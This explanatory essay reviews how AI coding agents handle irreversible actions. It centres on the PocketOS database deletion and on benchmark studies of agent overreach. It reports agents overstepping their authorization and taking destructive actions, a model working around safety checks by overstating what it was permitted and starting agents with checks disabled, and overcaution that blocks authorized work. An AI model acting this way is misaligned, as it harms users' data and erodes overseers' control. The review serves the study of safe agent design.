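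### Warnings and cheap trials

An explicit warning can replace experience that a person doesn't have and may not survive getting. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, reading the odds more than doubled the share of students who took the certain loss over the rare large one. But people tend to give a described rare event more weight than its probability justifies, so a warning can start a learning trap. A warning can also wear off. In repeated choices between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people at first tend to accept the certain loss, but they switch to the gamble after fewer than five trials with feedback. There is a 77% chance that a 1-in-20 loss won't occur in five trials, so most people will not have seen the large loss when they switch.

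Trials with little at stake work best against learning traps. In the earlier example, 30% of learners dropped a good option after one bad result. If everyone had to try it several times and judge by the majority of results, 22% would be wrong after three tries and 16% after five. Liquin and Gopnik's fourth study suggests that required trials can work in practice, since far more adults found the correct rule when the researchers made sure they saw every combination. Teodorescu and Erev draw a parallel with the part of cognitive-behavioural therapy that encourages patients with depression to resume old activities and try new ones. In a 1996 study, that part reduced depression as much as the full therapy did.

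A few easy trials can create false confidence about rare dangers. Someone who tests a tool five times has a 95% chance of missing a danger that occurs in 1% of uses. It takes hundreds of trials to learn much about a danger this rare, so the trials have to be harmless as well as easy to run. They could be run in a simulation, for example, but only if it reproduces the danger.

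## How AI agents act when an action may do lasting harm

Software companies often test changes in a staging environment, a copy of their system, before customers see them. Mistakes there should do little harm. In April 2026, an AI agent working on a staging task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses.

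### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. During a routine task, it found that access credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token for managing web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. A single request deleted the production data in nine seconds.

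The backups on the volume seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April.

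Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and agrees with Crane on the main events. The agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted the volume, although nobody had told it to delete a database. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's route had no such delay. They differ on the safeguards. Crane writes that every Railway token allowed every action and that the backups were stored on the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, though the website did not make the choice obvious, and that Railway also kept backups elsewhere.

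Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether production shared the volume, and had broken its rules. Crane calls the reply a confession, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, when it could draw on the rules, the request and the outcome. A language model can compose a plausible explanation from such material whether or not it made any such guess beforehand. Both companies describe the request and its effects, but the only evidence of the guess is the agent's later reply. Whether the agent broke its rules is also open to interpretation, because the sentence it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, and does not mention storage volumes.

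A cautious person might have stopped when the credentials didn't match, or after finding a token meant for another job. The clearest point to stop was just before sending the deletion request. Unlike a player in a bandit task, the agent could have learned what the request would do without sending it, by reading Railway's documentation or asking Crane. It could also have reported the problem and left the task unfinished.

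Asking would have taken little time. Suppose a question delays the work by five minutes and deleting the wrong volume takes 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to repair. If the user's answer would prevent the mistake, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5/2,400, or about 0.2%. If a busy user would catch only half of such mistakes, that threshold doubles to about 0.4%. The later recovery of the data doesn't change this, because the agent had no reason to count on it.

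Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated computers, and in February NDTV quoted the company's warning about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes further incidents inside the company, including attempts to alter a production database. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* says Amazon's cloud service had a 13-hour outage after an AI tool reportedly deleted a hosting environment, though Amazon blamed human error. These reports can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely write about the times an agent stopped to ask.

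### Tasks built from real cases

The PocketOS deletion was an example of overreach, in which an agent does something its user did not authorize while carrying out a legitimate task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured overreach with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. They expanded the set by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

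Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that count as overreach. In one task, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but has no permission to post from the user's account. In one run, it posted sensitive code on the forum before reporting the correct fix. The test environment doesn't block forbidden actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. A simulated user answers questions and refuses proposals to take forbidden actions, but never states the limits unprompted.

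Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it step by step. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The overall rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, about the same as the rate for all runs.

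Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. This rate holds only for tasks like theirs, each of which was derived from a case in which an agent overstepped and includes some pressure to overstep. The rate in everyday work may be much lower.

The most relevant comparison for cautious exploration used 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, such as losing important files or money. Agents took the forbidden action in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). People in the threshold task changed their choices much more than this when a bad payoff could end the round. The comparison between people and agents is loose because the harmful tasks included repairable damage, and Zhang and colleagues did not analyse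 lasting harm separately.

In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions or forged permissions in their materials (17.6%). For example, an approved route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The agent at PocketOS took such a shortcut when it used a token from another job.

Agents that asked the user a question before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. It doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because whatever makes an agent ask may also make it more careful in other ways. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every forbidden proposal, which a busy person might not do.

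Rates of overstepping also vary greatly between tests and between models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 15% of its runs on AuthorizationBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on a test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did so in that test. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI adds that evaluation awareness, when a model recognizes that it is being tested, limits what such results can show.

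### What changes when the prompt states the limits

Researchers testing for overreach must decide how much to tell the agent about what it may do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a lot can depend on this decision. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

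The researchers gave Claude Code 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. With the model GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped in none of the scenarios that included this statement and in 17.1% of those that did not. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% when the statement was left out. The version with the statement tests whether an agent obeys a limit it has just read, while the other tests whether it can work out the limit itself. The second is closer to normal use, because people rarely list everything an agent must leave alone.

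The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues also built a larger set of 500 scenarios that varied the wording, files and other features at the same time. The gap for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code shrank from 17.1 percentage points on the small set to 2.6 on the larger one. Results on the small set also varied between batches. A third model, MiniMax-M2.7, running in Claude Code without the statement, overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios in one batch and 6.6% in another.

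On the larger set, the choice of agent software, or harness, mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any difference between their three harnesses, including OpenHands, with rates from 18.1% to 19.7%. They gave every harness the same task context and task-specific tools, so the gap Qu and colleagues found may reflect the permission settings more than anything else about the software.

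Some of the flagged runs were also false alarms. Qu and colleagues used fixed rules to detect overreach, which flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs. Human reviewers agreed with 19 of these and found no cases that the rules had missed. The researchers trace the six false alarms to a faulty rule for one type of scenario.

### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent that does nothing never oversteps, so a low rate of overreach doesn't show that an agent is useful. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) therefore counts both overreach and excessive caution. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, if a user tells it to clean up generated files, it can reasonably move a thumbnail to the trash, but it may need to ask before permanently deleting it.

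Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally compared ten models with the majority label. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

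GPT-OSS-20B acted too freely more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and also held back unnecessarily more often, so the models differed in more than how readily they asked. Making GPT-OSS-20B ask more often would reduce the first error but increase the second, while better judgment about when to ask could reduce both.

Each student agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios, so some of the models' "errors" are matters of opinion. A high score can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checks for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user had asked for the action.

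When models judged a proposed action, most took the possibility of lasting harm into account. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs used to calculate them also differed in some other way.

A model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to how often it will ask the user. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked less often during the tasks than it had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The reason for the drop is unclear, because the tasks did not show the proposed action or mention permission, and a model could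 choose a different action.

Agents can also be too cautious, as two other benchmarks described in Pochampally's review of earlier work show. In AgentBoundary, models were good at blocking unauthorized actions but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. In SteerBench-Work, models that judged a proposed action held up authorized work far more often than they let unsafe work through. Needless questions can also make useful ones less effective. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, and that people who see many requests stop reading them closely.

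### Three causes that look alike

Someone who sees only the missing files can't tell why an agent deleted them. The agent may have failed to recognize the danger, recognized it and gone ahead, or misread what the user permitted.

Anthropic gives examples of unrecognized danger, such as an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one used only in tests. These are the closest to the cook who eats a poisonous mushroom because it looks like an edible one. The agent has generalized too far from familiar cases, and better information about the option would change its choice. Other harm comes from slips. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac because a command to remove three folders also included the symbol for the user's home folder. If that diagnosis is right, the agent issued a command it had not meant to issue, rather than misjudging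 an unfamiliar option.

The best evidence that AI agents sometimes recognize an action as harmful and take it anyway comes from analyses of a model's internal activity. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, though it may have known it was breaking a rule without expecting lasting damage. Pochampally also cites work by Tang and colleagues (2025), in which agents carried out risky commands that they recognized as dangerous when asked directly. This is weaker evidence, because a model that can identify a danger when asked may not have considered it while working.

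An agent can understand exactly what an action will do and still misread what it has permission to do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, occasionally worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. It can be hard to tell whether such an overstatement is an honest misreading or an excuse for ignoring the limits of permission. These workarounds, together with very rare cases in which the model started other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

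Changing what the agent is told would help separate the causes. In a simulated version of the PocketOS task, the user could explicitly allow the agent to delete an old volume, and only some runs would include a note that production still uses it. An agent that deletes the volume without the note but stops when it sees the note probably hadn't recognized the danger. In other runs, the user would say that the agent must not delete anything. If this stops an agent that went ahead despite the note, the agent had probably misread its permission. An agent that deletes the volume despite both the note and the ban is knowingly going ahead, unless it has overlooked or misunderstood them. In Qu and colleagues' small experiment, which resembles the permission test, a statement of consent removed most of the overreach, so misread permission probably caused much of it.

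In the sense of the human experiments, an agent fails at cautious exploration only when it does not recognize a danger. Someone in the threshold task who deliberately picks a square they know is below the line has not explored badly. No square in that task is forbidden or belongs to anyone else, so it does not test overreach, which can happen without any danger. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of overreach occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would not have given the agent a reason to stop.

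The PocketOS accident probably had more than one cause. If the agent did assume that the deletion would affect only staging, it failed to recognize the danger, and a check would have saved the database. But it also used a token meant for another purpose and deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. Both would have been overreach even if the volume had held only test data.

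## Which parts of human caution an AI agent could use

Suppose a user's laptop is nearly full and they ask an AI agent to free 50 GB. The agent finds 25 GB of temporary files that a build program can recreate, 15 GB of installers that the user can download again, and a 30 GB folder called export_old that nobody has changed for two years. The folder may be junk, or it may hold the only copy of some customer records. The agent can free only 40 GB without deleting it.

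The agent would treat this folder differently depending on which mechanism behind human caution it borrowed. A good behavioural target should protect the records and still let the agent do some cleanup.

### Staying close to what has proved safe

An agent could treat an action as safe only if it resembles actions that have already turned out well. SafeOpt does this for machines, and it improved a flying robot's controller without a failure. A small change to a controller's numerical settings usually has a small effect, but that isn't true of commands. On a Mac or Linux computer, `rm -r build/*` deletes the contents of a folder called build. With one extra space, `rm -r build /*` deletes that folder and then tries to delete everything else on the computer.

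An agent that judged similarity by spelling would consider the second command very safe. It might also delete export_old because it had deleted the folder export_tmp last week without trouble. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of the same problem. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to rate the two spots as very different.

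Staying close to safe options is a good target for an agent if it compares the effects of actions, such as which files disappear, whether copies exist and who uses them. Comparing the actions' names instead would make this target dangerous. The agent can often check the effects before acting, for example by listing the files that a command would delete.

### Making sure there is a way back

A harmless step can still leave an agent stuck. For instance, a rover might slide safely down a sandy slope that it can't climb back up. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, designed the SafeMDP algorithm to avoid such traps. Before it enters a new state, meaning a new place or situation, the state has to pass three tests:

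1. The state must be safe even on a pessimistic estimate. Suppose a known spot has a safety score of at least 5, the threshold is 0, and the score can fall by at most 2 per metre. Every spot within 2.5 metres then passes.
2. The agent must be able to reach the state in one step from the states it has already approved.
3. There must be a path from the new state back to the approved ones, and every state along it must pass the first test.

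Turchetta and colleagues proved that their SafeMDP algorithm will, with high probability, explore everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck. They tested it on digital terrain maps by having a rover explore an unknown area. The proof requires a safe starting point and safety scores that change smoothly. It also assumes the agent knows where each action leads and is unsure only whether the destination is safe. A software agent often doesn't know what a command will do, so it would have to find that out first.

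On the laptop, the temporary files and installers pass the return test as long as the build program still works and the downloads still exist, but the export_old folder doesn't. The agent could copy that folder to an external drive, check the copy and then delete the original, which would free 30 GB and still allow the folder to be restored. Moving the folder to the trash usually doesn't free any space, because the trash is on the same disk. Emptying the trash would free the space, but the folder could then no longer be restored.

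Applied strictly, the rule would also stop an agent from permanently deleting real junk, or private files that the user wants gone. A workable version would require by default that the agent be able to undo an action, and would require the user's explicit permission when it can't. The agent would also have to check whether the specific method it plans to use can be undone, since the undo period on Railway's website didn't cover the PocketOS agent's request.

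This is one of the best targets for software agents, because it reduces the harm from mistakes the agent doesn't foresee. But the idea comes more from robotics than from human psychology, since participants in the human experiments couldn't undo their choices.

### Keeping harm in a separate account

In Mahajan and colleagues' model of fear, later rewards can't cancel the memory of a punishment. Engineers do something similar with constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximizes its average reward while keeping a separate average cost below a limit.

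Suppose the agent values each gigabyte at 1 point and the loss of the customer records at −500, and there is a 5% chance that export_old holds the only copy. With a single total, deleting the folder is worth

30 − 0.05 × 500 = 5 points,

so the agent deletes it. A penalty above 600 would stop the agent, but if the folder were twice as large, the penalty would have to be above 1,200. With a separate limit of 0.5% on the chance of losing an only copy, the agent leaves the folder alone however much space it would free.

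The limit has to apply to each action. If it applies only to the average over many tasks, the agent can delete such a folder in one task out of ten. The average chance of a loss is then 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, which is within the limit, and the agent frees an extra 3 GB per task on average. An agent that maximizes its reward under an average limit has a reason to gamble this way.

Mahajan and Seymour point out that the method needs an explicit measure of harm and a limit on it. Some harms give no signal when they happen. If the user doesn't miss the records until an audit a year later, the agent's harm account stays at zero. The account should also include harm from doing nothing, for instance if the full disk belongs to a server that is about to stop taking orders.

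A separate account is well suited to harms that users can name in advance, such as losing the only copy of a file. It gives little protection against other harms. Mahajan and colleagues tested their version in simulated mazes where every painful square gave a clear signal, so their results provide little evidence about how it would work with files and databases.

### Relaxing as uncertainty falls

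People can safely be less careful in a place they know well. An agent could likewise ask before its first few deletions and stop asking after 20 without a complaint. This makes sense for temporary files, but the agent learns almost nothing about export_old from deleting them.

An agent may be uncertain about what a command will do or about what the user wants. Documentation and a trial run can settle only the first question. An agent can be certain that a deletion is permanent without knowing whether the user would agree to it. If its caution depended only on how predictable the result was, it would be less cautious about that deletion, even though the user might object.

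A lack of surprises may also mean only that the agent has avoided unfamiliar work. Mahajan and Seymour note that methods which adjust caution to how controllable a situation seems need little computation but steer the agent's experience towards predictable situations. And 20 deletions without a problem are far too few to rule out a rare disaster.

An agent could usefully become less cautious about actions it can undo, provided that it builds up trust separately for each kind of action and starts again when the setting changes. For permanent actions, it should stay careful for as long as the possible loss is large, even if the last hundred such actions went well.

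### Asking someone who knows

An agent that lacks evidence can ask a person who has it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) introduced PAINT, an algorithm that learns to recognize and avoid states the agent can't recover from, and requests help if it ends up in one. PAINT needed thousands of labels showing which states were reversible. Asking for help after a mistake works when someone can fix it, but nobody can restore a deleted export_old if there is no copy.

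*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that ask a mentor before they act. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximize its chance of getting through all its decisions without one. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. The total risk across all decisions therefore has to approach zero, not just the average risk per decision.

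The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalization": if the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L·d, where L is a constant.

Their first result is that, even with this assumption, an agent in the worst case must either keep asking indefinitely or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent can do better when the mentor follows a policy simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn. "Delete files above a certain age" is simple enough, as long as nobody deliberately chooses files whose ages fall exactly where the agent is unsure. For such policies, the agent's extra risk and the share of decisions on which it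 asks both approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

Plaut and colleagues extended this work to agents that also seek rewards, in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Their agent makes each decision as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, such as deleting a file.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar situations in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. It finds the one most similar to the present situation.
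3. If even that one is further away than a distance ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and remembers the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Now and then it also asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

In step 2, the agent considers only past situations in which the mentor took the same action. The mentor's having kept a hundred similar files is no evidence that deleting this one is safe. This rule limits the harm from each error, because the agent acts alone only within ε of a case where the mentor did the same thing. If L is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, each disagreement between the learning algorithm and the mentor adds at most 0.005 to the risk of catastrophe, so 20 disagreements add at most 0.1.

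A smaller ε makes the agent safer but makes it ask more questions. When situations differ in n independent features, halving ε can multiply the number of questions needed to cover the same range by 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten features.

The main theorem states that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking approaches zero. The approach can be extremely slow. With T decisions and n features, the agent asks at random with a probability of

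T^(−1/(2n+2)).

For a million decisions, the rate is 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. With ten features, the rate would fall to 10% only if the agent had 10²² decisions to make. The agent must also measure the similarity between situations perfectly, observe everything relevant about them and know what kinds of policy the mentor might follow. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage".

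### When the mentor says yes too easily

The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent whose mentor makes bad choices will learn to make them too. The mentor in the theory also chooses actions independently, whereas a real user often has to approve or reject an action the agent has proposed.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people do this. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

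People in the third group, who set standing rules, chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system asked, they often said yes. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with the user's approval. The rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than asking users to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Tiredness from too many questions probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups that approved actions, because people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts, while people asked about every action saw 18.

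Nothing real was at stake and the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show exactly why people approved so much, but it does show that asking protects the user only if the user gives a good answer. On the laptop, "May I delete old files?" makes it easy to say yes without thinking. The agent could ask a better question by stating that export_old contains customer records, that it found no other copy, and that deletion would be permanent.

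An agent may also fail to ask when instructed to. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. It makes sense for an agent to ask when the user knows something it can't find out, but software outside the model should block permanent actions until the user answers.

### Doing nothing when nobody can answer

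If the user is asleep, the agent has to decide alone. Liaw and Plaut model an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or carry out a policy it already has. The policy can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit. It works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

They first show why caution is necessary. Suppose the probability that a situation lies further than d from the familiar one is 1/d, for any d above 1. One situation in ten is then more than 10 away, and one in a hundred is more than 100 away. Each tenfold range of distances, such as 10 to 100, adds the same amount to the average, so the average distance is infinite. If losses grow with distance, an agent that always acts on its first turn has an infinite expected loss.

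If every situation is far from the familiar one, caution gives the agent no safe way to discover whether acting would help. Each time, it can either act and risk a huge loss or abstain and perhaps miss a gain, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall will approach zero.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. For T decisions, the region's radius is ln T, or about 7 for a thousand decisions and 14 for a million. If L is 1, the worst average loss inside the region is therefore about 7 or 14 times the largest possible gain.

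In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent with more decisions ahead can take larger risks because it has more time to make up for a loss. They acknowledge that errors in the model are irreparable only for a fixed number of decisions, since any single loss becomes small over a long enough future. In the threshold task, by contrast, a longer future meant more to lose. The model also doesn't fit the case of the lost customer records, which can't be recovered however many decisions the agent has left.

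If the range of situations the agent meets doesn't change, its average shortfall per decision approaches zero. But the guarantee is weak over realistic periods. An agent that never acts falls short by at most 1 per decision. If situations differ in only one feature and every constant is set to 1, the main term of Liaw and Plaut's bound doesn't improve on this until about 24 million decisions. The algorithm may do better in practice than its bound, but it assumes that situations arrive independently and that the agent knows L and the amount of noise.

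On the laptop, this agent would delete the 40 GB it understands, leave export_old alone and finish 10 GB short. That is reasonable if it tells the user what remains. But the agent learns nothing about the folder by leaving it alone, so it would reach the same point next month.

### Evidence of safety or evidence of harm

Inside the trusted region, Liaw and Plaut's agent stops only when it has evidence of harm. SafeOpt and SafeMDP require evidence of safety before they act. The two rules differ only when it is unclear whether an action is safe. In the table, anything below 0 counts as harmful.

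| Plausible range of the average reward | Rule that requires evidence of safety | Rule that stops on evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 | Act | Act |
| −0.2 to 0.6 | Stop | Act |
| −0.6 to 0.2 | Stop | Act |
| −1 to −0.2 | Stop | Stop |
| Unknown (never tried) | Stop | Act |

Evidence of harm takes time to collect. Suppose an action loses 1 point on average, its results have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent stops once its estimate is more than 3 standard errors below zero. After k tries the standard error is 1/√k, so the agent typically needs ten tries before it stops. That is acceptable if the action is a slow way of compressing log files, but if each try deletes the only copy of a folder, ten folders are lost. The rule also depends on the harm showing up quickly, and lost records may go unnoticed for some time.

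By contrast, the rule that requires evidence of safety can keep an agent away from a harmless option forever, a problem called a learning trap. An agent could use both rules and choose between them based on whether it can undo the action. For example, it could experiment freely with compression, which it can reverse, but require proof of a second copy before permanently deleting anything.

### Copies, rehearsals and whose harm counts

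A person who misjudges a mushroom may poison the people at one meal, but an AI agent can make a mistake on thousands of computers at once because every copy runs the same model. Suppose 1,000 copies each clean one laptop, with a 1% chance of deleting something vital. If their mistakes are independent, about ten users will lose data, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If the 1% is instead the chance that the model has misunderstood what export folders are for, every copy shares the error, so there is a 99% chance that nobody loses data and a 1% chance that all 1,000 users do. The average is ten in both cases, but a shared error makes a very large loss much more likely.

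Caution that is enough for one person may therefore not be enough for a widely used agent. Developers can limit the damage by starting with a few laptops and waiting long enough for users to notice a problem. Copies of an agent also have an advantage, because one accident can lead to a correction for all of them, whereas people have to learn from each other's accidents one at a time.

Unlike a cook trying an unfamiliar mushroom, an agent can also often rehearse a risky action first. For example, it can run a command on a copy of the disk and compare the files before and after. When a trial puts almost nothing at risk, an agent has no reason to imitate the timid search of people who could lose the rest of a round. But the copied disk must be separate from the live data. The PocketOS agent deleted live data while working on a staging task.

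The greatest difference is whose harm counts. A forager protects its own energy, and a player in the threshold task protects their own remaining picks, but an agent should protect its user's data, money and time. If an agent's session ends early, the user may lose a few minutes of work, whereas losing customer records could ruin their business. Mahajan and Seymour include a component fault in a robot among the internal threats that self-preservation should guard against. A robot that protects its motors may serve its owner well, but a software agent that treated its own shutdown the way a forager treats starvation might resist a user trying to stop it.

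### Human habits to leave out

A forager close to starving may be right to gamble on a hunt. But an agent that is 10 GB short and running out of time should report the shortfall instead of gambling on export_old, because failing the task isn't the worst outcome. Developers could push an agent toward such gambles by penalizing unfinished work too heavily.

Agents also shouldn't copy how people neglect rare dangers they haven't experienced. An agent can read a warning in the documentation before every deletion, and it doesn't have to let 20 good results outweigh that warning. It shouldn't avoid a whole category of actions because one went wrong, either. If deleting an installer once caused a problem, the agent should find out what was special about that installer.

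In the fear model, even a pleasant surprise makes the learner more likely to withdraw. Surprise is a good reason for an agent to look more closely, but if a command frees more space than expected, the agent may only need to check what the command deleted. People in the threshold task rarely tried options that could have enlarged their safe set. An agent that will clean the same laptop every month has more reason to try them, for example by asking once what the export folders are for and remembering the answer.

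### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers already describe some of this caution in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), the company explains that its models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The export_old folder is such a situation, because the instruction "free 50 GB" doesn't settle what the user would want done with it.

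One of the Spec's five values is harm minimization, which means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The firm boundaries resemble a separate account for harm, since even a large benefit can't justify an exception. Honesty, another of the values, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. An agent that followed it would tell the user that it had found no second copy of the folder.

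The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier was more concrete about mistakes. It gave wrongly deleted files as an example of a misunderstood task. To avoid such misunderstandings, it advised models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions where appropriate. For errors in carrying out a task, it recommended controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. These aims can conflict, since an agent that fills in a detail wrongly may delete the wrong folder, and one that asks about every detail isn't much help.

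In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For caution, the difficult cases are those where the evidence is incomplete and both acting and stopping could do harm.

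People often overlook rare losses they haven't seen. If an agent overlooks a danger in the same way, guidance about foreseeable consequences won't help it. The guidance would protect users better if agents also treated a lack of information about a permanent action as a reason to check.

The new section on human oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the danger of self-preservation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under this section, models should remain correctable, make their errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. The article also quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

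## Human results as a baseline for testing AI agents

Written guidance doesn't show how an agent will behave, so developers also need tests. Human results can make the test scores easier to interpret. If an agent crosses a safety threshold in 10% of rounds, it matters whether people with the same information do so in 2% or 30%. Several research groups have given language models and people the same decision tasks, although few of these tasks involve danger.

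### High scores from different habits

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 360 people, 120 in each of three tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and must learn that the decks with larger immediate gains pay less in the long run. All five models outscored people on this task.

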